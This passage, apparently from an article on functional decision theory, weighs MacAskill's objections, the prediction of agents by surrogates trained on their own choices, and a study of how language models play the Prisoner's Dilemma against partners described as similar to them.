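MacAskill objects that most predictors don't contain anything like the agent's decision procedure. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where someone comes from. An agent following FDT should treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, so it would two-box in most realistic versions of the problem FDT was designed to solve. The decision theorist Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that supporters of FDT could accept this.

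Unlike the predictor that asks about nationality, a surrogate trained on the target's own answers learns from outputs of the target's decision procedure, though it may not contain a model of the target's reasoning. If the procedure gave a different output in this situation, it would presumably have given different outputs in similar situations before, and the surrogate would have learned to predict differently. FDT could therefore count some of the surrogate's accuracy as real dependence on the procedure. The amount depends on how closely the target's outputs on different prompts are linked, and FDT has no agreed method for working this out.

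Shapira and colleagues' bargaining experiment mixes the two kinds of prediction. Their predictor had an AUC of 0.67 when it knew only how other models had played, and 0.83 after it had seen 16 of the target's games. The first figure rests on the kind of correlation in MacAskill's example. The improvement came from the target's own past decisions, so it is the part that a follower of FDT has the best reason to take into account.

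MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice can jump implausibly. A series of tiny changes could turn a lesion into a predictor, and at some point the advice would suddenly switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. Surrogates form a similar series, from a table of averages through a small distilled model to a copy of the target. The objection is strong if dependence is all or nothing. If dependence grows gradually, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they mention weakened dependence, the advice switches where D passes 0.001, and at that point the two choices are worth almost the same.

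MacAskill also objects that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator might display a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. Whether it computes the negative of each answer or the same answer in different notation depends on what the minus sign means in that country. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sketches a version of FDT that avoids defining when two algorithms are the same. Demski prefers to judge whole policies by their expected value before the agent learns anything about its situation. This approach needs no such definition when an agent's policy affects a surrogate through the surrogate's training data, because that effect is an ordinary causal one.

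### How language models reason about similar agents

Language models differ in how they handle such problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis argued that this is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player's choice serving as the prediction. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled its choice ten times at each level.

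Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Most treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as an EDT agent would. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's choice, as a CDT agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits neither theory, since it cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation rate then fell to 0% as the similarity rose further. A model could therefore choose differently if told how well a surrogate predicts it, and a surrogate trained only on choices the model made without that information might miss the change.
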